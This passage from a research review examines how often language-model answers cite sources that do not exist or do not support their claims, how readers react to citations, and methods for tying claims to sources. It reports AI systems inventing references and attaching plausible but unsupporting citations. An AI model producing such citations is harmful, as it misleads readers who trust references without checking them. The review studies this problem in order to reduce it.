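Unlike these studies, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) isolates the effect of passing a claim from one agent to another. Cao and Dou used short claims from a fact-checking dataset. Each claim had too little evidence to confirm or refute it. They sent the claims through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one but received no new evidence.

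When all five agents used the same model, 74.7% of the claims kept their meaning after one agent and 62.7% after five. In a chain of five different models, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. By the end of the mixed chain, on average, 59% of each summary's factual content was unsupported by the original claim. Most of the decline came after the fourth model, Mistral 7B, so the choice of models or their order may matter more than the number of handovers.

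Cao and Dou then had the agents pass on each claim with a structured record of its source, evidence and support status. About 96% to 97% of the claims now kept their meaning through all five stages. The record also had a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged the agents to copy it. Cao and Dou did not test which part of the record caused the improvement, and they used only small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

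Readers may not notice this kind of damage. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found text more polished and credible after AI systems had passed it along 100 times, although it conveyed the facts less well.

### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple ways to improve AI-Q's citations. One replaced the researcher's notes, the least reliable text in the system, with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". They tested each change separately on 50 tasks, including the 20 from the earlier analysis.

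| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (±3.9) | 87.6% (±3.0) | 52.6 (±0.4) |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% (±4.1) | 94.1% (±2.0) | 52.4 (±0.7) |
| Added instruction | 69.6% (±3.2) | 91.0% (±2.3) | 52.6 (±0.6) |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points. Precision rose by about three points with the instruction and by between six and seven with the extracts, while report quality barely changed. The gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors, shown in brackets, so they could be due to chance. A task-by-task comparison of the versions would give a clearer answer, but the paper does not report one.

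The instruction seemed to change how the orchestrator cited. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%. Reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations must therefore have risen together from about 22% of its errors to about 47%. The drop in the total number of errors cannot fully explain this rise. Some sentences that would have had no citation probably gained one that did not fully support them, which readers are less likely to notice than a missing citation.

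NVIDIA has since changed AI-Q's design. The *Architecture Overview* describes a version in which a separate writer agent normally produces the final report, so the orchestrator's error rates may not apply to current versions.

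## What readers do with citations

Once a wrong citation is in the finished text, only a reader who checks it can catch it, and what they find depends on how thoroughly they check.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the link | A source that does not exist | Any real source, whatever it contains |
| Reading the title | An off-topic source, such as the ophthalmology paper cited for vaccine efficacy | A source on the right topic that lacks the claim |
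| Reading the abstract | A paper with a different main finding or patient group | An error in a detail that the abstract leaves out |
| Reading the relevant passage | A plausible source that does not contain the claim, such as the OECD report cited for pension figures | A false statement in the source itself |

Quick checks, such as reading only the title of a cited page, find few citation errors. In Onweller and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, 52.3% of citations failed the fact check but only 6.3% led to an off-topic page, so reading only the titles would have caught at most about one failure in eight.

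An invented source can pass a careless check because a made-up PMID usually opens some real record. A search listing doesn't prove that a paper exists either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent papers, listed only because other papers cite them.

### Whether citations raise trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. In spring 2024, Li and Aral recruited 4,927 US adults, who read answers from Google's AI search summaries to the same nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. They randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable references and 814 to see them without. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

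References significantly raised trust in the answer and willingness to share it. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. It was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation.

Li and Aral also randomly varied the quality of the references. In the invalid version of an answer, they replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or hallucinated one, and this had no detectable effect on trust. They didn't change the references in the answers about inflation and vaccines because Google's originals were already hallucinated. Even these references raised trust in the answer about inflation.

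This doesn't quite show that people trust fake references as much as real ones. Only one reference in an answer changed, and a reader would probably notice the change only by opening that reference. If the comparison included the two unaltered questions, they would also have shrunk the difference.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some saw the top Google results for the answer, while others saw only irrelevant pages, taken at random from other participants' questions.

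| Citations per answer | Mean trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 959 |
| 5 | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust detectably more than one did.

After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their data support this only weakly. Based on the group sizes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of random citations is −0.1 to 0.3. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

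The relevant pages came from searches based on a finished answer, and nobody checked whether they supported it. The experiment therefore compares on-topic pages with off-topic ones and does not show how readers respond to an on-topic page that lacks the claim.

### How often people check

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants checked the citations, which in this experiment meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. About 42% of participants checked at least once. The share was 25% among those who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five.

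Readers had to hover to see the address, so the share of answers for which someone read a cited page must have been lower. But the participants earned two dollars and had no stake in the answers. A scientist who plans to rely on a claim may check more often.

People who checked citations tended to trust the answer less. Their average trust was 7.55 when they checked a random citation, not detectably different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. An obviously irrelevant address may therefore cancel the benefit of a citation. But sceptical people may be more likely to check, and there were few checks to analyse. Seeing a random address did not detectably lower people's trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

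Li and Aral found the opposite association. Participants with more trust in the AI answers clicked more links, though they spent less time on the content. The study's design may partly explain this, because the group with references had both higher trust and more links to click. Neither study assigned people to check or not check citations, so neither can show how checking affects trust.

### Votes for answers with more citations

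Larger datasets come from websites where people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from 13 models with web search. They estimated the effect of citations with a model of this form:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (difference in number of citations)

β was 0.209 for the normalised difference. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

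For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also labelled whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so either kind raised the chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot, such as those to loosely related pages or to pages whose content differed slightly from the claim. The link between citation count and votes is also only an association, since answers with many citations may have had other qualities that people liked.

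Researchers seem to be more discriminating. On *SciArena*, a similar website, researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that the number of citations influenced votes much less than in Search Arena, and that voters clearly preferred citations that matched the claims.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as entropy:

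diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to one paper give a diversity of 0, and one citation to each of four papers gives 2. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects had the same direction in a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators.

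At a fixed level of diversity, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited, so the researchers may have disliked repetition more than long reference lists. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims.

Expert-style comparisons do not all agree. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that responses with more citations consistently received higher preference scores, often beating answers with a few well-chosen sources. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from other qualities, but the *OmniScientist* analysis does not appear to.

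These preferences affect more than the individual reader because developers use such votes to train models. If voters reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, training on their votes does little to make a model produce supporting ones instead.

### How often human authors misrepresent their sources

Readers of journal articles also encounter inaccurate citations. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, meaning statements that cite a source, whether or not they repeat its words. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

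In 8.0% of quotations there was a major error, meaning the source did not support the statement at all. In one example, authors making a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% had minor errors, such as "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted citing a review instead of the original research as an error.

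These rates depend strongly on the denominator. Authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so an article with 100 references contains about 156 quotations. If 24 of those are wrong, the rate is 24% per reference but 15% per quotation. In their 2015 review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge estimated a total error rate of 25.4%, which fell to 17.0% when they later recalculated it with estimated numbers of quotations. Another review, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, reported errors in 14.5% of quotations, compared with 24.1 errors per 100 references.

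The 16.9% total and the 15.9% of wrong-paper citations in OpenBioRQ are close, but they measure different things. OpenBioRQ excludes partial support from its rate, which leaves out most minor errors, and would count a review that contains the claim as support. The 8.0% rate of major errors is the closer comparison.

Even that comparison doesn't show that AI systems make twice as many serious errors as people. The human figure comes mostly from peer-reviewed articles, while the AI answers were unedited responses to unsolved questions. People judged the articles and language models judged the answers, and changing the judge alone moved the AI rate by about five percentage points. Human error rates also vary widely. Baethge and Jergas expect a new study of the same kind to find a total rate between 5% and 46%. A fair comparison would have the same raters check human and AI texts on the same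 topics without knowing which were which.

### Fake references in published papers

Many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors, who should be better placed than most readers to notice them. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search, for example because of formatting errors, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline. They attributed the increase since then to invented references.

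| Repository | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles in biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four repositories gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which suggests that authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up. The estimate also depends on ordinary search failures staying at their earlier rate, but Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative.

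Screening removed only a minority of these invented references. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

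In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a separate audit in *The Lancet*, covering almost 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

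In the Lancet audit, Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was about 1 in 370. The difference in dates explains some of this gap, but the difference in methods probably explains more. Topaz's team checked only references with a PMID and excluded the other 23%, as HealthDay (2026) reports. An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so the excluded references probably included many invented ones. The team also did not estimate how many invented references its method missed, according to Practical Neurology.

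Both audits tested whether references exist but not whether they support the text. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented references and harder to detect. The older studies of medical journals are consistent with that. Their rate of major errors is about 30 times the estimated share of invented references in PubMed Central, although the samples are very different.

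### Whether a real but wrong paper misleads more

Jeong's hypothesis that citing the wrong paper does more harm than citing an invented one is strongest for readers who make only a quick check. Someone who opens the link to an invented source will usually find nothing and become suspicious. If the link leads to the wrong paper, the same reader finds a real journal article and may stop checking, more confident than before.

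But most readers may not check at all, and to them the two citations look the same. Suppose that a share c of readers open the link, that all of them notice if the source is missing, and that a smaller share r read enough to notice that a real paper does not support the claim. Then:

share misled by an invented source = 1 − c

share misled by a wrong paper = 1 − r

difference = c − r

The difference can't be larger than c. If readers opened links as often as Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over them, citing a wrong paper would mislead at most about ten percentage points more readers than citing an invented one. The difference could be larger among doctors or scientists who check more often.

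Jeong would have some reason to worry even without this difference. In his audit, citations to the wrong paper were more than twenty times as common as invented identifiers, so they could mislead far more readers even if both were equally convincing. Software can also remove invented references much more easily, which would leave readers with mostly wrong-paper citations.

However, the difference between individual citations may not be large, because invented references are not always obvious and some wrong papers are easy to recognise from the title. The Lancet letter, as reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, describes invented references as often correctly formatted, with real researchers as authors and plausible dates. The hypothesis is most plausible for papers on the right topic, such as those that the non-expert in Jeong's spot-check accepted but the model judges rejected.

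None of the experiments on readers directly compared invented references with real but irrelevant ones. Li and Aral grouped broken, invalid and hallucinated references together, and Ding and colleagues used random real pages but no invented ones. In Search Arena, irrelevant pages were nearly as popular as supporting ones, but the study didn't compare them with pages that don't exist.

Researchers could directly test how citations affect readers by randomly giving each reader one of five versions of an answer that differ only in their citation. The versions would cite a supporting paper, a real paper on the right topic that lacks the claim, a real paper on another topic, an invented paper, or nothing. Some of the claims would have to be false, because a wrong citation for a true claim does not leave the reader with a false belief. The links would have to work as they normally do, and the researchers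 would have to record who opened them and how much they read. Doctors or scientists making a realistic decision would be better participants than people paid a small fee to rate answers.

The test would also need many participants if they were free to ignore the links. Suppose 10% open them and, among those readers, a wrong paper misleads 50 percentage points more people than an invented one. The difference across all readers is then 5 points, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. Asking a separate, randomly chosen set of participants to open every link would reveal the effect with far fewer people and also show whether checking itself changes trust.

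## Ways of tying claims to sources

Because most readers don't open the sources, developers have tried to prevent or repair wrong citations before an answer reaches them. Software can guarantee that a source exists and that a quoted passage appears in it. A person or a model still has to assess whether the passage supports the claim, and it is even harder to establish whether the model that wrote the answer used the passage.

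| Method | What it assures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citing only retrieved documents | The source exists | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Checking a quotation by string match | The quoted words are in the source | Whether those words support the claim |
| Choosing evidence before writing | The model had the passage in view as it wrote | Whether it read the passage correctly or answered from memory |
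| Searching for a source afterwards | The source exists and probably fits the topic | Whether the source supports the claim, which it did not produce |
| Using the model's attention | The model attended to the source while writing | Whether the source changed the answer or supports it |
| Training the model to cite | Better citations on average | Whether any particular citation is right |

### Citing only retrieved documents

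The simplest protection against invented references is to have the model cite sources only by number. In RAG systems that number their documents, the model writes a number after each claim, and software can then replace it with the stored title and address. The software can also reject any number that matches no document. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained to cite sometimes write such numbers.

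This method also prevents some citations to the wrong paper. The ophthalmology study cited for vaccine efficacy would probably not have appeared in a search for vaccine trials, so the model could not have cited it by mistyping a number. But the method doesn't stop the model from wrongly citing a plausible document that the search did return, such as the OECD report cited for pension figures. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the search index, and Google Scholar lists some papers that don't exist.

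### Checking quotations by string match

A quotation lets the reader check one passage instead of a whole paper, and software can confirm that the passage appears in the paper. GopherCite (2022) was an early attempt to back a model's answers with verbatim quotations. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested how well newer models quote when instructed to. Its benchmark has 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers in eight fields. The model answers a question about one paper and attaches a quotation to each claim, and a program searches the text of the PDF for the quotation.

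An exact search would reject many genuine quotations, because text extracted from a PDF contains stray spaces, words hyphenated across lines and joined letters. The program cleans up both the quotation and the paper's text before comparing them, and if they don't match, it tries again with all the spaces removed. Imran and Solanky decided against comparing meanings, because an invented sentence on the right topic would pass that test.

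Eight models answered the same 100 questions. A Gemini model also graded the facts in each answer from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Quotations matching an expected passage | Factual accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 71.6% | 4.80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.0% | 74.4% | 4.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5% | 49.1% | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 64.7% | 4.97 |
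| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 72.3% | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 56.9% | 4.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 77.6% | 4.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 66.0% | 4.75 |

Every model scored nearly perfectly on factual accuracy, but between 15% and 30% of the quotations were not in the paper. The accuracy scores may be somewhat inflated, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions and expected answers. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models often copy a passage with a few words changed, and string matching does not distinguish these near-copies from fabrications. Imran and Solanky do not report how many of the missing quotations were near-copies.

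Models did worse on questions that combined distant parts of a paper, where the share of quotations found ranged from 44% to 82%. However, judging by the scores, only about 12 of the 100 questions were of this type.

Another group of questions contained a false premise, such as asking about the placebo group in a study that had none. A model passed if it refused to answer or if all its quotations were genuine. Judging by the scores, there were 23 such questions, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 each passed 20 and GPT-OSS-120B passed 11. This tests whether a model invents evidence, but not whether it detects the false premise, because a model could accept the premise, quote real but irrelevant passages, and still pass.

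With Anthropic's Citations API, the model points to passages in the supplied documents and software extracts the words, which avoids miscopying. The quotations are always genuine, but the reader still has to judge whether they support the claims.

### A genuine quotation that does not support the claim

Suppose a paper contains these two sentences: "In adults over 65 with normal kidney function, the drug reduced hospital admissions by 30%. The reduction disappeared after adjustment for smoking."

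Suppose a model writes that a drug reduces hospital admissions by 30% in people with kidney disease, and quotes "the drug reduced hospital admissions by 30%" from a study. In the PDF, the word "hospital" is split across two lines, so the extracted text reads "hospi-tal". A program that checks quotations removes the hyphen, finds the quotation and passes the citation. The quotation is genuine, but it omits the words just before it, which state that the patients in the study had normal kidneys.

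Other versions of the claim show what the program can and cannot detect.

| Claim | Quotation | Found? | Does the paper support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cuts admissions by 30% in people with kidney disease. | "the drug reduced hospital admissions by 30%" | Yes | No, the study covered a different population |
| The drug cuts admissions by 30% in adults over 65 with normal kidney function. | The whole first sentence | Yes | No, the claim drops the qualification about smoking |
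| In these adults, admissions were 30% lower with the drug, but not after adjustment for smoking. | Both sentences | Yes | Yes |
| The same claim as in the row above | Both sentences, with "vanished" in place of "disappeared" | No | Yes |

The program accepts two misleading citations and rejects a sound one because of a single harmless word. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would expose the first misleading citation but not the second, which a reader can detect only by reading the sentence after the quotation.

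A person or a model judge has to compare the claim with the quotation and some of the text around it. Raters agreed well on the clinical quotations in *Verifiable by Construction*, but raters who see only the quotation may all wrongly agree that it supports the claim, because the model that wrote the claim also chose where the quotation begins and ends.

### Quotations inside the answer

Yeginbergen and colleagues designed a format called FullCite, in which each claim in an answer is followed by the identifier of a document and the exact words that support the claim. They compared three ways of getting a model to use it:

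- With prompting, the instructions describe the format and nothing enforces it.
- With constrained writing, software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation. Inside a quotation, it allows only words that continue a passage in the document.
- With repair, the model writes freely, and software replaces each near-copy with the most similar passage from the cited document.

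The repair method measures similarity by the words that two passages share:

similarity = number of words in both passages / number of different words in the two passages together

The software accepts a match when the similarity is 0.7 or above. This fixes small copying errors but can hide a serious one. If a source sentence has ten different words, one of them "not", and the model's copy leaves out only that word, the similarity is 0.9. The software accepts the match and restores the "not", so the answer contains an accurate quotation that contradicts the claim before it.

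The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The table shows how closely the quotations matched the passages marked as evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows show results for rival methods. ReClaim also constrains quotations but does not name the document they come from. The other method writes an answer first and then searches the documents for matching sentences.

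| Method | ASQA (general facts) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained writing | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, repair | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompting | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained writing | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repair | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| ReClaim with Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 |
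| Searching after writing | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

Enforcing the format helped in most cases, and repair generally worked better than constrained writing, but Gemma-3-12B did better on biomedical questions with prompting alone. One of the rival methods had the best score on every dataset, so FullCite's main advantage is giving the reader both a document and a quotation.

The models were better at finding the right document than the right passage. With repair, Qwen3-8B scored 49.3 for documents and 24.2 for passages on the biomedical questions. The score counts only the marked passages, so it may exclude acceptable alternatives that the model chose.

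The strict format can prevent the system from answering. If an output breaks the rules, the system starts again, up to three times, and then returns a message that it cannot answer from the documents. It returned this message about 40% of the time on ASQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that many of those documents contain no explicit statement to quote, in which case declining to answer may be correct.

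Models also cited least on yes-or-no questions, under every method and on every dataset. They tended to answer "yes" or "no" first and add a citation only after another sentence or two. On the biomedical yes-or-no questions, the score for correct answers fell from 81.8 with prompting to 69.5 with repair and 63.9 with constrained writing. The researchers dismiss the higher score with prompting as a result of leaving out citations. That may explain the score, but it measures only whether the answers were right, so enforcing the format still made them less accurate. On short factual questions in biomedicine, by contrast, the score rose from 42.2 with prompting to about 52 with either of the other methods.

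### Choosing the evidence before writing

Attribution-first systems choose the sources for each claim before writing it, which takes several model calls per answer. In one such method, "Attribute First, then Generate", which Yu and colleagues used as a baseline, the model selects passages from the documents, plans which of them each sentence will draw on, and then writes the sentences one at a time. Since the passages for each sentence are already chosen, the software can add the references without having to infer where they belong.

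This method gives stronger evidence than most that the source led to the claim, but not proof. A model given the right passage can still misread it, or write something from memory that the passage happens not to contradict.

Yu and colleagues ran the method with the small model Llama3-8B on the three ALCE datasets. They scored citations with F1, which combines precision and recall, and scored correctness separately. The last method in the table is a simpler form of early selection, in which ChatGPT extracts key snippets from the documents and Llama3-8B writes its answer from them.

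| Method | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents and an instruction to cite | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Attribute First, then Generate | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Writing from extracted snippets | 48.5 | 11.6 |

Attribute First, then Generate did worse than a plain instruction on both measures. The researchers tested it as a competitor to their own method and used a small model, which may struggle to follow a plan with several stages, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a stronger model. The snippets improved citations considerably but halved correctness, probably because the extraction step discarded some of the text that contained the answers. Any system that narrows the evidence early can lose information it needs for a complete answer.

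### Finding a source for a finished claim

Other tools start with an existing claim and look for a paper to cite. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such an agent and tested it on the 130 computer science excerpts in CiteME, where the task is to name the paper each excerpt cites.

An earlier agent, CiteAgent, searched titles and abstracts and tried to open PDFs, but often could not open them. CiteGuard can also search the full text of papers for a phrase and retrieve the three sentences on either side of the excerpt. The table gives the average share of correct answers over five runs.

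| Agent and model | Correct paper found |
|---|---|
| CiteAgent with GPT-4o | 35.4% |
| CiteGuard with GPT-4o | 45.1% |
| CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 | 59.7% |
| CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% |
| People | 69.2% |

The new search actions added about ten percentage points, and replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 added another 23. On 20 biomedical excerpts, CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 found 28.3% of the papers and CiteAgent found 26.6%, a difference of one correct answer in 60 over three runs. There is therefore no real evidence that the new actions help in biomedicine.

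Some of CiteGuard's apparent mistakes were acceptable. When the researchers also accepted papers that experts considered at least as good as the original, the share counted as correct for GPT-4o rose from 45.1% to 62.9%. Reading whole papers instead of searching inside them improved accuracy by about three points but roughly doubled the amount of text the model had to process.

Choi and colleagues also tried the opposite task, giving GPT-4o a claim and the paper its author had cited and asking whether the citation was correct. GPT-4o accepted only 16% to 17% of these citations when given the abstract and 36% to 38% when given the full text. This is direct evidence that relying on abstracts makes correct citations look unsupported. GPT-4o accepted no wrong papers, but a tool that deleted every citation it rejected would also delete most of the correct ones. Some of these rejections may occur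 because computer scientists often cite a paper to credit a method, and the paper may not state the claim in the sentence.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, trains a small model for this search, starting from Qwen3-4B and using reinforcement learning on 350 passages. The model made eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it chose the paper that the author had cited and 0 otherwise. In the training of agents such as Search-R1, the reward depended on the answer and not on the citation.

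Training raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from papers published in 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7%, and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model, reached 72.0%. Taking the first search result for a fixed query gave 35.5%. Training also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages from 42.9% to 54.1%, although the model was trained only on computer science.

AttriCite can choose only papers that its search has returned, so accuracy is the product of two shares:

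accuracy = share of passages for which the search found the right paper × share of those for which the model chose it

before training: 58.64% × 84.22% = 49.4%

after training: 68.12% × 87.73% = 59.8%

Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from better searching. The model was already fairly good at identifying the right paper once a search had returned it.

The tools would probably be less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only passages whose paper appeared among the top 20 results of at least one simple search. Every passage also had a correct answer, but an AI-generated claim may be false or have no source. The tests don't show how often the tools would then return a convincing paper instead of nothing.

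Both tools score a choice by comparing it with the author's own citation, without checking whether the paper supports the statement. Human authors also cite papers that don't support their statements.

### Finding sources from the model's attention

Instead of searching outside the model, a developer can look at which documents it attended to as it wrote. Buchmann and Gurevych tested this with a system called Citention, which scores every document in the context. For each attention head, it measures how much attention each word of the answer gives to the document and takes the average. If three words give a document 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, that head's score is 0.2. The document's total is a weighted sum over all the heads:

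document score = weight₁ × score from head 1 + weight₂ × score from head 2 + …

The researchers compared three ways of weighting attention heads. The simplest, ICR, weights all heads equally. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best pick out relevant documents in training examples. AT2 learns weights that predict how much removing a document would change the probability of the answer. Only AT2 is designed to estimate a document's influence on the answer, and it predicts the effect of removing text, whereas ContextCite removes text and measures the result.

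Citention can then combine these scores with the probability of the model's own citation and with scores from two search programs. It cites the documents with the highest totals.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Besides CiteControl, they used questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and summaries of government reports (GovReport). For these two datasets, they checked with an automatic metric whether the two highest-scoring passages supported the text. For each of the six models, QR's average was at least five percentage points higher than that of the model's own citations.

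Results on CiteControl were more mixed. For the two larger Qwen models, having the model write its own citations worked better than any other single method. The attention methods had trouble with yes-or-no answers and the earlier steps of multi-step questions, where the search programs did better.

Combining all the methods improved on the models' own citations for every pairing of model and dataset except Qwen3-32B on GovReport. The average relative gain was at least 5%, enough to raise a score of 60 to 63. The gain is modest but fairly dependable, and it suggests that models sometimes contain information about the right source that their written citations leave out.

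The method has practical limits. It needs access to the model's internals, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it. The model computes attention scores as it writes, but fast software usually discards them, and recovering them takes another pass through the text. Citention also requires the number of documents to cite as an input. On CiteControl, the researchers took this number from the known answer, which a real system would not have.

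### Training models to cite

Yu and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a marker such as "[3]" because the same symbol refers to a different document in every answer. Their method, C2-Cite, replaces the marker with a set of numbers that represents the average meaning of the words in the document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether a citation should come next. If so, the system compares the model's current state with each document's average and cites the closest match, so it can cite only documents it was given.

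The table shows averages over the three ALCE datasets for versions of Llama3-8B. The last column shows correctness on QAMPARI, the dataset of questions with list answers.

| Method | Citation F1 | Correctness | Correctness on QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cite, no training | 35.3 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Training on synthetic cited answers | 32.8 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| Front, the best earlier method | 50.3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
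| C2-Cite | 53.2 | 24.3 | 13.8 |

C2-Cite improved on Front by 2.9 points for citations and 3.6 for correctness. Matching a citation to the average meaning of a document should work well when the documents cover different subjects. It may work less well when a scientist is comparing reports of ten trials of the same drug, because their average meanings would be very similar.

Training a model to cite can make its answers worse. Yu and colleagues trained one model on synthetic answers with citations and another on the same answers without citations. The model trained with citations gave fewer correct answers. The researchers suggest that citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned earlier and draw its attention away from the content. C2-Cite seems to avoid much of this loss, and its average correctness is the highest of the models compared. On the QAMPARI dataset, however, the untrained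 model was correct more often than any trained model. When they trained C2-Cite on better data, its citation score on QAMPARI rose from 18.5 to 29.6, but its correctness fell from 16.6 to 13.8.

### Training on written reasoning

A model can also learn to assess its documents before it answers. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open-weight models to write their reasoning in a fixed form:

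1. The model labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, and notes its key fact.
2. It decides how the documents relate, for example whether they agree, conflict or include outdated information.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses if the evidence is insufficient.

The researchers trained four models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 other questions, using three sets of instructions that were 1,965, 195 and 40 words long. This gave twelve comparisons between a trained model and the original.

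Training made the models cite much more often, but not more accurately. The share of supported claims with at least one citation rose by 36.3 percentage points on average, so readers could check more of the claims. Precision, the share of cited documents that supported the claim, barely changed, falling by 0.3 points.

Even the increase depends on the instructions. The 40-word instructions never mention citations, and the original models given them cited a source for only 4% to 14% of supported claims, while the trained models had learned to cite without being asked. Across the twelve comparisons, the change ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 87 points, so a developer who already gives detailed instructions may gain little from the training.

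When the researchers gave the trained models correct labels and key facts for every document, precision rose in all twelve cases, by 3.3 points on average. Misjudging documents therefore explains some of the wrong citations, but most must arise later, when the model attaches documents to particular claims.

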